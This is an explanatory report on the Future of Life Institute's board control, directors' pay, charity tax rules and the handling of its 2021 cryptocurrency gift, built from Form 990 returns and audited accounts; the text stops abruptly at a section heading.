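# Leadership, board control and financial transparency at the Future of Life Institute

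## The Institute, its founders and the rules for American charities

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American charity that campaigns and makes grants to reduce large-scale risks from technology, chiefly advanced artificial intelligence (AI) but also nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Five people founded it in March 2014. It is best known for an open letter of March 2023 that called on AI developers to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. In October 2025 it published an appeal for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. It also tries to influence governments directly. FLI's *Our people* lists 38 staff, 20 of them in policy, with posts for Europe, the United Nations, Britain and the American states.

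Until 2021 FLI was small. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a page in the news organization's database of charity tax returns, shows revenue of between $2.1 million and $3.3 million in each year from 2015 to 2019, then only $482,479 in 2020. Net assets (what the charity owned minus what it owed) were $2,360,211 at the end of 2020. FLI had reported no salaries through 2020 and relied partly on volunteers. Its revenue over those first seven years totaled about $13.5 million. In 2021 it reported contributions of about fifty times that amount, $670.5 million, nearly all from one gift of cryptocurrency.

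It is fair to ask to whom FLI answers, because whoever controls that much money can decide which researchers get grants and which policies get a well-funded campaign. A charity has no shareholders to object. Taxpayers also have a stake, since donors can deduct what they give to FLI. In governance guidance from 2008, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) said that it reviews who sits on charities' boards partly to spot insider transactions that could misuse charitable assets. FLI itself objects to a lack of accountability in others. On a page that links to its list of former volunteers, the Future of Life Institute's *Past volunteers*, it says that companies are developing frontier AI in an "unsafe and unaccountable manner".

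### The five founders

Max Tegmark chairs the board. He is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he works on AI and physics, and has written two bestsellers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark* page, he also founded the Foundational Questions Institute, which funds research in physics, and the Improve the News Foundation.

Meia Chita-Tegmark is the board's secretary and has been a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. She is married to Tegmark, according to SCAI's *Max TEGMARK*, a biography on a Singapore government website.

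Anthony Aguirre runs the staff as president and chief executive. He is a physicist with a chair at the University of California, Santa Cruz. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre* page, he helped create the forecasting site Metaculus and founded the Foundational Questions Institute with Tegmark. The same page still gives his titles as executive director and board secretary, though Chita-Tegmark is now the board secretary.

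Jaan Tallinn is known as a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa, and is now an investor and philanthropist. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn* adds that he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, and was once an investor director of the AI company DeepMind. Viktoriya Krakovna (FLI now spells her first name Victoria) has worked as a research scientist at DeepMind, which Google owns. Two of the five founders have therefore had ties to DeepMind, one of the companies whose work FLI wants to restrain.

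All five appear on FLI's first tax return, for 2014, and the same five make up the board today.

### What a board does and who appoints it

FLI incorporated in Pennsylvania. State law governs how a charity makes its decisions, and federal tax law determines whether it pays tax and what it must disclose. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) define a charity's governing body as the people whom state law authorizes to make governance decisions for it, usually a board of directors. The board hires the chief executive, approves pay and budgets, and can dissolve the organization. Federal tax law generally does not prescribe a particular structure, so a charity does not lose its exemption merely because it has few directors or because they know each other well.

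Some charities have members, which the IRS defines as people or organizations, other than the directors themselves, with a legal right to take part in governance or to receive a share of the assets. Members may elect the board or approve its larger decisions. Each year a charity must state whether it has members, whether anyone outside the board can appoint directors, and whether any decisions need outside approval. If all three answers are no, the sitting directors fill vacancies themselves and nobody else inside the organization can vote them out. The remaining checks come from the IRS, state authorities, the courts, and donors who might stop giving, although a donor who has already made an outright gift has little left to withhold.

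The IRS also has a definition of an *independent voting member*, and it is narrower than the everyday word. A director has to pass four tests for the whole tax year:

1. Neither the charity nor a related organization paid the director as an officer or employee. (Pay from an unrelated party for work done for the charity can count against the director too.)
2. The director did not receive more than $10,000 from them as a contractor, leaving aside reasonable pay for board service.
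3. Neither the director nor a family member took part in a transaction that the charity must report as a dealing with insiders.
4. Neither of them took part in a transaction of that kind and size with a related organization.

In one IRS example, a director is not independent because the director's child earns $40,000 working part time for a related charity, even though the director personally received nothing. The tests are not based on donation size, friendship or length of service, so a large donor, a founder or the chairman's oldest friend can be independent. The charity may rely on directors' answers to an annual questionnaire. It reports how many directors are independent but need not name them.

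Under the same return's definition, a *conflict of interest* arises when someone in authority could gain financially from a decision, directly or through family or a business. Divided loyalty alone does not qualify, so directors who sit on the boards of two charities can vote to send money from one to the other without a conflict, provided they receive no material financial benefit. This distinction is important when the same people run several charities.

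### Public charities and private foundations

A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code is a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity. The IRS's *EO operational requirements* describe the typical private foundation as controlled by a family or small group, with much of its money coming from a few sources and from investments. The law sets stricter rules for private foundations because they are less open to public scrutiny.

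Private foundations pay tax on their investment income. The IRS also lists strict limits on self-dealing (transactions between a foundation and its insiders), limits on business holdings and a requirement to distribute money every year. Directors can personally owe tax for violations. *Understanding Form 990-PF*, a guide from the tax-filing company Tax990, puts the investment tax at 1.39% and the minimum annual payout at 5% of investment assets. A foundation with $500 million invested would therefore have to pay out about $25 million a year. It would also have to publish the names of its large donors.

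The IRS's account of family control describes only the usual case, and a board of five friends can legally run a public charity. Whether a grantmaker like FLI, which is not a church, school or hospital, counts as a public charity usually depends on where its money comes from.

### How one gift can upset the public support test

The *public support test* covers the current tax year and the four before it. A charity adds up its total support, including gifts, grants and investment income, and works out what share came from the general public, government or other public charities. That share must be at least one third.

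Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), a private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. Any excess still counts toward total support. The IRS treats spouses, certain other relatives and companies they control as a single donor. The limit does not apply to grants from government or from other publicly supported charities.

Take an invented charity with 100 donors, each of whom gives $50,000 over the five years. Total support is $5 million, the cap is $100,000 per donor, and every dollar counts, so public support is 100%. Now one more donor gives $95 million. Total support becomes $100 million and the cap rises to $2 million. The charity can count the original $5 million and $2 million of the new gift:

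($5 million + $2 million) ÷ $100 million = 7%

More generally, if the small donors give *P* and one very large donor brings total support to *T*, the public share is *P*/*T* + 2%. For this charity, the share drops below one third once the large gift exceeds about $11 million.

A charity can keep its status despite the drop. If its share is at least 10%, it can still qualify if the facts and circumstances show that it is publicly supported. In the example, this option is available only for a gift of up to $57.5 million. A charity that reaches one third in one year also keeps its status for the next. It may also exclude an *unusual grant* from the calculation. This is a substantial gift from a disinterested person that was attracted by the charity's public support, was unexpectedly large, and is big enough to endanger the charity's status. Excluding the $95 million gift returns the share in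 the example to 100%.

The relief may not last, because the income from an excluded gift stays in the calculation. Suppose the charity invests the $95 million and earns 4% a year in interest. Five years of that add $19 million to total support and nothing to public support, and the share falls to $5 million out of $24 million, or 21%. (Profits from selling the investments would not count on either side.)

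A different version of the test suits charities that earn fees. According to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, they can count income from their charitable activities toward the public share, but no more than a third of their support may come from investment income and unrelated business income. A charity that meets neither version and has no other ground for public status must file as a private foundation.

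### Supporting organizations and donor-advised funds

A charity with hardly any public donors can also avoid private foundation status by existing to support another charity. The law calls this a *supporting organization*, and it may do only what supports or benefits the charities it serves. The IRS's *Supporting organizations* sorts these organizations into three types by how closely they are bound to the charities they support. In Type I, the supported charity controls the supporting organization, typically by appointing most of its board. In Type II, the same people control or manage both, typically because a majority of one board also forms a majority of the other. Type III covers looser ties and carries extra tests.

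All supporting organizations must stay responsive to the charities they serve. The IRS presumes that Type II organizations do so because the same people control both the organization and the charity, so this shared control is the safeguard. "Disqualified persons", mainly large donors, their relatives and their businesses, may not control a supporting organization, but this rule does not count people who are disqualified only because they manage the organization. Type I and Type III organizations may not accept gifts from people who control the supported charity's board. The IRS does not list this ban or a minimum annual payout for Type II, whereas some Type III organizations must distribute at least 3.5% of their assets, with certain adjustments, or 85% of their income if that is more.

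A *donor-advised fund*, by contrast, is an account at a sponsoring charity. The IRS explains that the sponsor takes legal control of the money once the donor has paid it in, while the donor keeps the privilege of advising on grants and investments. The Council on Foundations' *Legal Background on the Charitable Purpose of Donor-Advised Funds* quotes the statute, which requires the sponsor to own and control the account. Donors have no right to direct the sponsor, but they open these accounts because they expect it to listen to their advice. When a charity pays into such a fund, the legal recipient is the sponsor, and the payment alone doesn't show an outsider where the money will end up.

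### How to read Form 990

Form 990 is the annual return that most sizable public charities file with the IRS, and anyone may read it. The IRS acknowledges that some people have no other source of information about a charity. The form's instructions and the IRS's *Required filing (Form 990 series)*, a list of the attached schedules, describe the following parts that bear on control and money.

| Part or schedule | What the charity reports there |
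|---|---|
| Part VI | Number of directors and of independent directors; family and business ties; members' rights; conflict-of-interest policy; how the board sets pay |
| Part VII and Schedule J | Pay of directors, officers and the best-paid staff, including pay from related organizations |
| Schedule A | Ground for public charity status and the public support calculation |
| Schedule B | Large contributions |
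| Schedule I | Grants within the United States |
| Schedule L | Transactions with insiders |
| Schedule M | Gifts other than cash |
| Schedule R | Related organizations and dealings with them |
| Schedule O | Written explanations of answers elsewhere |

A charity has to list every current director in Part VII of Form 990, paid or not. It reports pay from the charity and pay from related organizations in separate columns, so a director who gets nothing from the charity may still get a full salary from a related organization.

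Whether two organizations are *related* depends on control. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule R (Form 990)* (2024), a person or group controls a nonprofit if it has the power to remove and replace a majority of the directors. A charity also controls another if its own directors, officers, employees or agents make up a majority of the other's board; sharing only a minority of directors is not enough. Organizations controlled by the same people are related as "brother/sister" organizations, and a supporting organization is always related to the charity it supports.

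The largest omission is donors' names. Charities must give the IRS the names of large contributors on Schedule B, but the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) allow the public copy to leave out names and addresses. The amounts remain public unless they would identify the donor. A charity that excludes an unusual grant also publishes the amount without naming the source. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* confirms that private foundations cannot withhold donors' identities in this way.

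A charity can keep much else private. It must say whether it keeps minutes of board meetings, but it need not publish them. Federal tax law does not generally require it to release its bylaws, conflict-of-interest policy or financial statements, unless they were part of a public filing such as its application for exemption. If two directors are related, the charity need only give their names and the words "family relationship".

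A charity generally cannot file one combined Form 990 for itself and its affiliates, so a reader who wants the whole picture has to collect several returns and match the payments between them. *Audited accounts*, the financial statements that an outside accounting firm examines, may combine organizations under common control. In these accounts, *funds functioning as an endowment* are money that a board has chosen to invest for the long term although no donor required it. Despite the name, the board can later decide to spend it.

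## What the tax returns show about the board, family ties and pay

FLI's annual returns for 2014 through 2024 list the same five directors in every year except 2020, when ProPublica lists only the three officers and omits Tallinn and Krakovna. The two probably never left the board, since both are listed again in 2021 and Tallinn has served since the founding, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page.

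The offices have changed hands more often. Every return lists Tegmark as president, and Tallinn has never held an office, but the other three have passed the jobs of secretary and treasurer among themselves.

| Tax year | President | Secretary | Treasurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | Tegmark | Krakovna | Chita-Tegmark |
| 2020–2022 | Tegmark | Aguirre | Chita-Tegmark |
| 2023 | Tegmark | Chita-Tegmark | Aguirre |
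| 2024 | Tegmark | Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark | Nobody |

The 2024 entry looks like a mistake. Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes data from charities' returns, lists Aguirre as "Executive Director/board Secretary" and Chita-Tegmark as "Board Secretary" that year. But a note in the same return discloses a family relationship between the "board president and treasurer", which makes sense only if Chita-Tegmark was still treasurer. FLI may have copied the note from an older filing. The same sentence appears in Civic Intelligence's 2022 entry for the Lightcone Foundation, a Nevada charity with several of the same directors. Chita-Tegmark was treasurer of both organizations that year. The discrepancy is small, but it leaves unclear who was FLI's treasurer in 2024. FLI named Aguirre as the person who keeps its books.

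(Anyone searching the returns by name should know that Meia Chita-Tegmark appears as Mihaela from 2022 on.)

### When Aguirre became president

Tegmark is listed as president in these tax returns, but the titles have changed again since the latest one. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's website listed him as founder and chair, and Aguirre as president and chief executive.

The date of the change is unclear. SCAI's biography of Tegmark, dated April 26, 2025, still calls him president. He and Aguirre signed the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) as president and executive director, respectively. FLI posted that report in May 2026, but its opening letter looks ahead to 2025, so they may have written it long before. The notes to the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, dated June 16, 2026, refer to the "current Executive Director".

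Aguirre's title probably changed some time between late April 2025 and July 2026. Read literally, these documents put the change in June or July 2026, but old titles often stay in use after a change. FLI's staff page still has Aguirre under the heading "Executive Director", right above his new title.

The new titles fit the work better than the old ones did, though the same five people still hold the votes on FLI's board. Aguirre first appears as executive director in the 2022 return. For 2024, FLI reported that he worked 38 hours a week and Tegmark 16, although it still named Tegmark as its principal officer. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), the affiliated charity that helps start new organizations, made a similar switch much earlier. Its 2022 return on Civic Intelligence shows that Aguirre replaced Tegmark as president on October 30 of that year.

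### Which directors count as independent

In its 2024 tax return, FLI reported five voting directors, two of them independent. It answered no to all three questions about members and outside control, so the directors fill any vacancy themselves.

FLI did not name its two independent board members, but they can be identified by elimination. Aguirre fails the IRS's first test of independence because FLI paid him a salary, and Tegmark fails it because a related organization paid him $457,840. That leaves Chita-Tegmark, Tallinn and Krakovna as candidates for the two places.

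Chita-Tegmark received no pay in 2024, so her own pay does not stop her from counting as independent. Her husband's pay probably does, as the child's pay does in the IRS's example. The returns show no pay to Tallinn or Krakovna in any year, and FLI reported no insider transactions in 2024 that would disqualify either of them. The two independent directors are therefore almost certainly Tallinn and Krakovna, though this is an inference.

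Lightcone's 2022 return supports part of this claim. Lightcone had four directors that year (Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn) and counted one as independent. FLI, a related organization, had paid the first three, so the independent director must be Tallinn.

FLF had the same four directors in 2022 but counted all four as independent, so its count and Lightcone's cannot both be right. In the same return, FLF listed FLI as a related organization but entered zero for every director's pay from related organizations. It also ticked the box indicating that neither it nor any related organization paid a director. FLI's return shows that it paid three of them a total of $949,392 that year. On the IRS's tests, Lightcone's count looks correct and FLF's looks wrong. This is a reason to treat independence counts in general with some caution, since each charity works out its own and an outsider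 usually has no second return to compare.

A director can also count as independent under the IRS's tests while having close ties to the charity. Tallinn is a founder, has sat on the board from the start and, according to FLI, has donated to FLI in the past. None of that counts against him under the tests. FLI says its conflict-of-interest policy binds him like any other director. Krakovna is also a founder, but she did not sit on the FLF or Lightcone boards in 2022, so she was the only one of the five not helping to run all three charities that year.

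### The marriage

FLI's 2024 return mentions only a "family relationship", which is all the form requires. FLF's 2022 return states that Max Tegmark and Mihaela Chita-Tegmark are married.

The marriage mattered most to FLI's governance before 2023, while Chita-Tegmark was treasurer and her husband was president. A treasurer normally keeps an eye on what the president wants to spend, which is harder to do well when the president is her husband. The arrangement probably mattered little while FLI was a volunteer group with a couple of million dollars, but it was still in place in 2021 and 2022, when FLI received its huge gift and passed most of the money on. Chita-Tegmark was also treasurer of FLF and Lightcone in 2022, and both named her as the person who kept their books.

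The returns contain no evidence that the couple misused this position. Outside accountants have audited FLI's accounts. FLI reported in 2024 that a committee oversees the audit, but did not name the committee's members.

### What the directors earn

FLI paid no director before 2021. According to its *2022 Annual Report* (2023), it began in 2021 to turn from a small, largely volunteer-run group into an international organization, and in 2022 it restructured and hired more staff. FLI had four employees in 2021, according to Intellispect, another site that republishes charities' returns, and 29 by 2024.

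The table gives the directors' pay as ProPublica extracts it from the returns. "Benefits" covers what the form calls other compensation.

| Tax year | Aguirre | Tegmark | Chita-Tegmark | Tallinn and Krakovna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2021 | $62,118 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2022 | $391,144 | $466,421 | $91,827 | $0 |
| 2023 | $466,686, plus $26,903 in benefits | $409,755, from a related organization | $27,077 | $0 |
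| 2024 | $474,839, plus $38,783 in benefits | $457,840, from a related organization | $0 | $0 |

In 2021 Aguirre and Tegmark each worked 15 hours a week for FLI, but only Aguirre was paid. In 2022 three of the five directors were paid, and they received 46% of FLI's salary spending. That share fell as FLI hired more people. From 2022 to 2024 Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark together received about $1.45 million, and Aguirre received about $1.4 million including benefits.

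Aguirre's 2024 salary was 1.8 times that of the next-highest-paid employee, Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's work on possible futures and received $260,134. Civic Intelligence calculates that FLI's top pay was higher than at 91% of similar charities, but this is a rough guide because the site uses its own categories of field and size to decide which charities are similar.

ProPublica's summary puts FLI's "executive compensation" for 2024 at $513,622, which covers only Aguirre's salary and benefits. It leaves out Tegmark's $457,840, about half of the two leaders' combined pay, which is in a separate column because another organization paid it.

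Tegmark's pay also did not fall when his reported hours did. Civic Intelligence lists him as working 33 hours a week for FLI in 2022 and 2023, and FLI reported 16 hours a week for 2024. If his pay was entirely for FLI work, it came to about $240 an hour in 2023 and $550 an hour in 2024. These rates are uncertain because the hours are FLI's own estimates and he may also have done other work for whoever paid him. FLI gives no reason for the drop in hours.

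### Who paid Tegmark in 2023 and 2024

The column for pay from related organizations gives the amount but not the payer. The payer at first appears to be the Beneficial AI Foundation, a small charity that Tegmark runs as president and treasurer. Civic Intelligence's page about him lists the same $457,840 for 2024 beside the foundation's name, under "Benefits".

That label is probably misleading. The page also shows $466,421 in "Benefits" beside Lightcone for 2022, and Lightcone's return shows that FLI paid that money. So the column seems to include pay from related organizations, and the Beneficial AI Foundation was probably reporting a salary that someone else paid. The page lists the foundation's own payments to Tegmark as zero. The salary would also have been a large expense for the foundation, which had $721,000 in assets in 2024 according to Grantable, a database for grant seekers.

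FLF is the better candidate. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* for 2023 show that FLI owed related parties $246,251 at the end of the year and nothing a year earlier. Tegmark's pay moved off FLI's books that same year. The 2025 accounts show a similar debt of $430,343, which FLI owed FLF for consulting fees that FLF had paid on its behalf.

The reported hours are also consistent with FLF covering FLI's consulting costs. FLI's 2024 return lists nobody as working more than three hours a week for related organizations, so whoever paid Tegmark seems to have paid him mostly for his work at FLI.

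Still, this is not proof. The debts are year-end balances and do not match Tegmark's pay in any year, and FLF could have hired other consultants for FLI. If FLI filled in the form correctly, no unrelated employer, such as MIT, paid him for his work at FLI, because FLI answered no to a question about such payments.

FLI's 2025 accounts disclose $470,826 in payroll to one director and $333,185 in consulting fees to one director, without naming either. The payroll is almost certainly Aguirre's, since he was the only director on FLI's payroll in 2024 and the amount is nearly the same. The consultant is probably Tegmark, the only other director with a six-figure income from the group in 2023 and 2024. If so, he may have received more from related organizations, since the disclosed figure covers only what FLI itself paid.

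If the consultant was Tallinn or Krakovna, FLI had at most one independent director left in 2025, because fees of that size disqualify a director from counting as independent. The 2025 return should show whether it was one of them, since Form 990 requires charities to list directors' pay by name.

### How the board sets pay

FLI reported in 2024 that a subcommittee of independent directors set pay. The subcommittee looked at comparable jobs at American nonprofits of similar size and at what people had earned in their previous jobs.

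If FLI uses "independent" in the IRS's sense, the subcommittee must consist of Tallinn and Krakovna, the only two independent directors. This is a real safeguard because Aguirre does not vote on his own salary, but it also means that two founders set the pay of another founder with whom they have shared a board for a decade. FLI reported that Tallinn and Krakovna each spent one hour a week on its work.

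FLI did not say which nonprofits the subcommittee used for comparison or how it weighed the two benchmarks, which could lead to quite different pay. For instance, a senior professor at a leading university might earn more than the head of a typical charity with a $17 million budget.

It is less clear who approved Tegmark's pay in 2023 and 2024. FLI paid him in 2022, and Lightcone explained in its return that FLI had set that pay under FLI's own policies. If the paying organization generally sets the pay, then FLF or some other affiliate decided what Tegmark earned in the later years, and FLI's subcommittee may have had no say. Krakovna was not on FLF's 2022 board, and Tallinn was the only director on it who was neither on FLI's payroll nor married to someone who was.

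### Conflicts of interest

ProPublica labels FLI's 2022 return "Reported conflict of interest transactions". It explains the label on other charities' pages, such as ProPublica's *Pacific Neuroscience Institute Foundation*. Charities must report loans, grants and business dealings with insiders on Schedule L, and insiders can include officers, their relatives and businesses they control. Such transactions can be fair. ProPublica's summary of the FLI return does not identify the people involved or the amount.

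The obvious explanation is that FLI paid both Tegmark and his wife, Chita-Tegmark, in 2022, so each was a director with a relative on the payroll. But FLI also paid Chita-Tegmark $27,077 in 2023, while her husband was still president, and ProPublica attaches no such label to that year. FLI may have filled in the form differently, or the 2022 transaction may have been something else, such as a contract with a director's company. The large transfers to affiliated charities in 2022 are a less likely explanation, since the form has a separate schedule for dealings with related organizations.

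Whatever it was, the transaction could have cost a director independent status for 2022, since the IRS uses Schedule L for that test too.

For 2024, FLI reported that it made no loans or grants to insiders and did no business with them. It said that every director and officer had filed a disclosure statement, that the entire board had reviewed the statements, and that "no conflicts of interest were identified". That finding presumably excludes the directors' own pay, which the subcommittee handles. The procedure depends on the directors' candor, because the same five people write and review the statements.

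It also depends on the narrow definition of a conflict, which requires a financial benefit. Intellispect lists a $3.25 million grant from FLI to the Improve the News Foundation in 2021, for "improved truth-finding tools". Tegmark was president of both charities at the time, which many people would call a conflict in everyday speech. But Civic Intelligence shows that the foundation did not pay him, so the overlap alone was not a conflict for tax purposes, and ProPublica attaches no label to the 2021 return.

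### Who could outvote whom

Three votes normally carry a decision on the five-member board. If the couple, Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark, voted together and the two independ
directors, Tallinn and Krakovna, opposed them, Aguirre would decide. The couple and Aguirre, the three directors who have drawn pay, can form a majority without either independent.

This arithmetic assumes that FLI's bylaws require a simple majority. FLI reported that it keeps minutes of its board and committee meetings, but Form 990 does not require it to disclose how directors voted, whether a director left the room when a decision concerned a spouse, or whether the independent directors have ever blocked anything. The return therefore can't show whether the board always does what Tegmark wants or regularly overrules him.

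## What the records show about where the 2021 gift went

The largest decisions FLI's board has made were about the money it received in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, puts the gift at $665.8 million, its value when FLI received it. At the end of 2022, FLI had $11.6 million.

FLI's tax returns and accounts explain the fall almost to the dollar, but give much less information about who received the money. FLI gave away $372.7 million in 2022. About half went to charities run by its own directors, and nearly all the rest has no named recipient in the public databases that list its grants.

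### How the gift shrank in 2021

FLI's 2021 return, as Intellispect reproduces it, shows non-cash gifts of $665,882,523 and about $4.6 million in other gifts. It also shows a loss of $123,558,439 on asset sales, equal to 19% of the gift's recorded value. FLI owned only $2.4 million at the start of the year, so nearly all of the loss must have come from selling the donated cryptocurrency or assets bought with the proceeds.

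FLI could have sold carefully and still received less than the gift's recorded value. A charity records donated coins at their market value on receipt, which is the going price multiplied by the number of coins. Nobody can sell a very large holding at the going price, because selling pushes the price down. The price may also have fallen for other reasons while FLI was selling. The return gives only one total for the year, so an outsider can't separate the two effects.

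FLI spent little in 2021. It made $13.5 million in grants, including $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that manages accounts for other donors. The rest included the $3.25 million grant to Tegmark's Improve the News Foundation and $120,000 to The Future Society for advocacy on the European Union's AI Act. FLI's other spending that year was about $2.5 million.

At the end of 2021 FLI had $78.0 million in cash and savings, $335.0 million in securities that were not publicly traded, and $123.9 million in "other assets". The other assets may have been cryptocurrency that FLI had not yet sold, but this is uncertain because FLI does not seem to report such holdings under a fixed category on its tax returns. Its accounts show $25,031 in digital assets at the end of 2023, and its 2024 return lists exactly that amount under savings.

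The table follows FLI's net assets through both years. Amounts are in millions of dollars and may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of the year | 2.4 | 537.1 |
| Contributions | +670.5 | +0.02 |
| Dividends and interest | +2.6 | +4.4 |
| Losses on sales and investments | −123.6 | −150.8 |
| Grants | −13.5 | −372.7 |
| Other spending | −2.5 | −6.3 |
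| Remaining difference | +1.2 | 0 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | 537.1 | 11.6 |

The remaining $1.2 million in 2021 probably came from a rise in the value of investments that FLI still held. Form 990 does not count such gains as revenue.

### Why $525.5 million left in 2022

FLI's net assets fell by $525.5 million in 2022. Grants accounted for 71% of the fall and investment losses for 29%. Running costs added about 1%, and the year's income offset most of that.

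The investment loss of $150.8 million comes from a statement by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the German parliament's register of lobbyists. ProPublica's extract from FLI's tax return lists a loss of $90.0 million for the same year. Both figures can be right, because the return includes only losses on assets that FLI sold, while the statement also includes declines in the value of assets it did not sell. Those declines must therefore come to about $60.8 million.

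ProPublica lists FLI's 2022 revenue as minus $85.6 million because the figure includes the loss on sales. Subtracting expenses gives a deficit of $464.7 million, and subtracting the $60.8 million as well gives the fall in net assets to within $9,430. The return lists $9,429 more in expenses than the statement, perhaps because FLI treated some investment fees differently in the two documents. That accounts for the difference, apart from a dollar of rounding. The agreement is reassuring because the statement in the register has no auditor's report attached.

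FLI had only $11.4 million in investments left at the end of the year, so most of the $60.8 million fall in value was probably on investments that it gave away as grants without selling them first.

Neither document identifies the investments that lost money. The loss was 28% of what FLI owned at the start of the year. Both shares and cryptocurrencies did poorly that year.

Over the two years, FLI lost $274 million on sales and investments, or 41% of the gift's recorded value of $665.8 million. It made $386 million in grants. FLI therefore had the full amount to give away or keep only on paper and for a short time.

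### Who received the 2022 grants

Kindora, a database for people seeking grants, lists 24 FLI grants with their recipients and purposes. Its dates are unreliable. It puts the largest grant, $162,587,667 to the Lightcone Foundation, in 2025, although Lightcone reported receiving exactly that sum in 2022.

Another database, Grantable, makes it possible to work out the right years. It also counts 24 grants, with three in 2021, five in 2022, four in 2023 and twelve in 2024. FLI's returns identify the grants for 2021 and 2024, which leaves nine to divide between 2022 and 2023. Grantable calculates that FLI's giving fell by 29.7% from 2023 to 2024, so the four 2023 grants must total about $8.9 million. Only one set of four among the nine adds up to that amount, and it includes a further $6.5 million for Lightcone.

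The other five grants must belong to 2022:

| Recipient in 2022 | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | $162,587,667 | To establish the foundation |
| Future of Life Foundation (FLF) | $25,025,000 | To establish and fund the foundation |
| Improve the News Foundation | $2,950,000 | To improve the "informational ecosystem" |
| Biocomplexity Survival Alliance | $1,113,685 | To launch a platform for conserving biodiversity |
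| Good Ventures Foundation | $161,865 | An AI fellowship program |
| No named recipient | $180,871,303 | |
| **Total** | **$372,709,520** | |

Grantable's chart of FLI's giving is further evidence that these are the right five grants. The chart peaks at $79 million, and the five grants total $79.3 million without the $112.6 million of Lightcone's grant that it received in securities.

Lightcone and FLF together received $187.6 million, leaving $185.1 million for everyone else. Only $4.2 million of the remainder has a named recipient. Of that, $2.95 million went to Improve the News, which Lightcone's return lists as a related organization, and less than $1.3 million went to two unrelated recipients.

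FLF's own return confirms the amount of the grant but does not identify the donor. According to Civic Intelligence, FLF reported $25,025,000 in contributions in 2022. It listed FLI as a related organization but did not report any of the contributions as coming from one. This looks like another mistake in that return, since FLI described the grant as going to a related organization.

FLF's public support calculation shows that the money came from a single source. FLF counted $500,718 as public support, or 2% of its total support, which is the result the test gives when one donor subject to the cap provides all the contributions.

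### The $180.9 million without a named recipient

Nearly half of what FLI gave in 2022 is missing from both databases. The money probably went abroad.

FLI's statement lists the entire $372.7 million as grants to charitable organizations, so the missing part is probably not prizes or fellowships for individuals. A charity must name the American organizations to which it grants more than $5,000, and the databases seem to record those grants fully. For 2024, the twelve grants they list add up exactly to the domestic total on FLI's return. Foreign grants, however, appear by region and without names in the data that Civic Intelligence takes from FLI's public 2024 return, including $665,111 to sub-Saharan Africa and $331,550 to Europe. A very large foreign grant in 2022 would leave this sort of gap.

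An obvious candidate is Future of Life Institute Europe, in Geneva. Lightcone's 2022 return lists it among seven related organizations, describes its activity as "grantmaking", and names FLI, FLF and Lightcone as its controlling organizations. It is the only one of the seven outside the United States. The recipient could also be an unrelated foreign charity, but FLI would then have given that charity more than all its other known grants to unaffiliated organizations combined, and such a large grant would probably be publicly known.

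It is still a guess, based on circumstantial evidence, that the missing money went to the Geneva body. No record names that body as the recipient, and the money could have gone to several places. The foreign schedule of FLI's 2022 return (Schedule F) should show at least how much went to each region. A figure of about $181 million for Europe would make the guess much stronger.

Affiliates received 51% of FLI's grants in 2022 if none of the missing money went to them, and 99.7% if all of it did.

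### Lightcone's first year

FLI created the Lightcone Foundation in 2022 with a grant of $162.6 million. The foundation is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong. It is registered in Nevada, and its stated purpose is to support FLF's charitable mission, mainly by making grants. Its first return is available on Siviq, the Civic Intelligence site.

The accounts for that year are simple:

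| Lightcone in 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Received from a related organization | $162,587,667 |
| Investment income | +$754,569 |
| Grant to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation | −$10,000,000 |
| Fall in the value of investments | −$5,648,996 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $147,693,240 |

The public copy withholds the donor's name, but FLI's matching grant leaves no real doubt that FLI was the donor. Of the total, $112.6 million arrived in two transfers of publicly traded securities. FLI reported holding no such securities at the end of 2021, so it presumably bought them during 2022 before donating them. The other $50.0 million was probably cash.

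By the end of the year Lightcone had invested almost everything. It held $129.5 million in publicly traded securities, $11.6 million in shares of closely held companies, $6.5 million in hedge funds, and $100 in cash. It had no employees and reported no expenses apart from its one grant. It also reported an independent audit, so either it was billed for the audit later or someone else paid for it.

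Lightcone's board consisted of every FLI board member except Krakovna, and only Tallinn counted as independent. Tegmark, Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark each reported spending one hour a week on Lightcone's work, and Tallinn reported 0.1 hours.

The transfer slightly changed who controlled the money. Krakovna no longer had a vote on it once it moved from FLI to Lightcone, and Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark went from two of five votes to two of four. If Lightcone's bylaws require a majority, the couple can block any decision there by voting together, whereas at FLI they need a third director to do so.

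Lightcone said it had identified no conflicts of interest in 2022. This is plausible under the tax form's definition, since Lightcone paid none of its directors. But with one exception, the people who decided to give away $162.6 million also received it on behalf of the new charity, and everyone on Lightcone's side was already involved with FLI.

Lightcone also classed all of its net assets as subject to donor restrictions. FLI had classed the same money as unrestricted, and it calls Buterin's gift unconditional. If both charities classed the money correctly, FLI must have added the restriction when it made the grant. The return doesn't include the terms. They may require only that Lightcone use the money for its stated mission, or they may limit how fast it can spend the money.

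### The donor-advised fund

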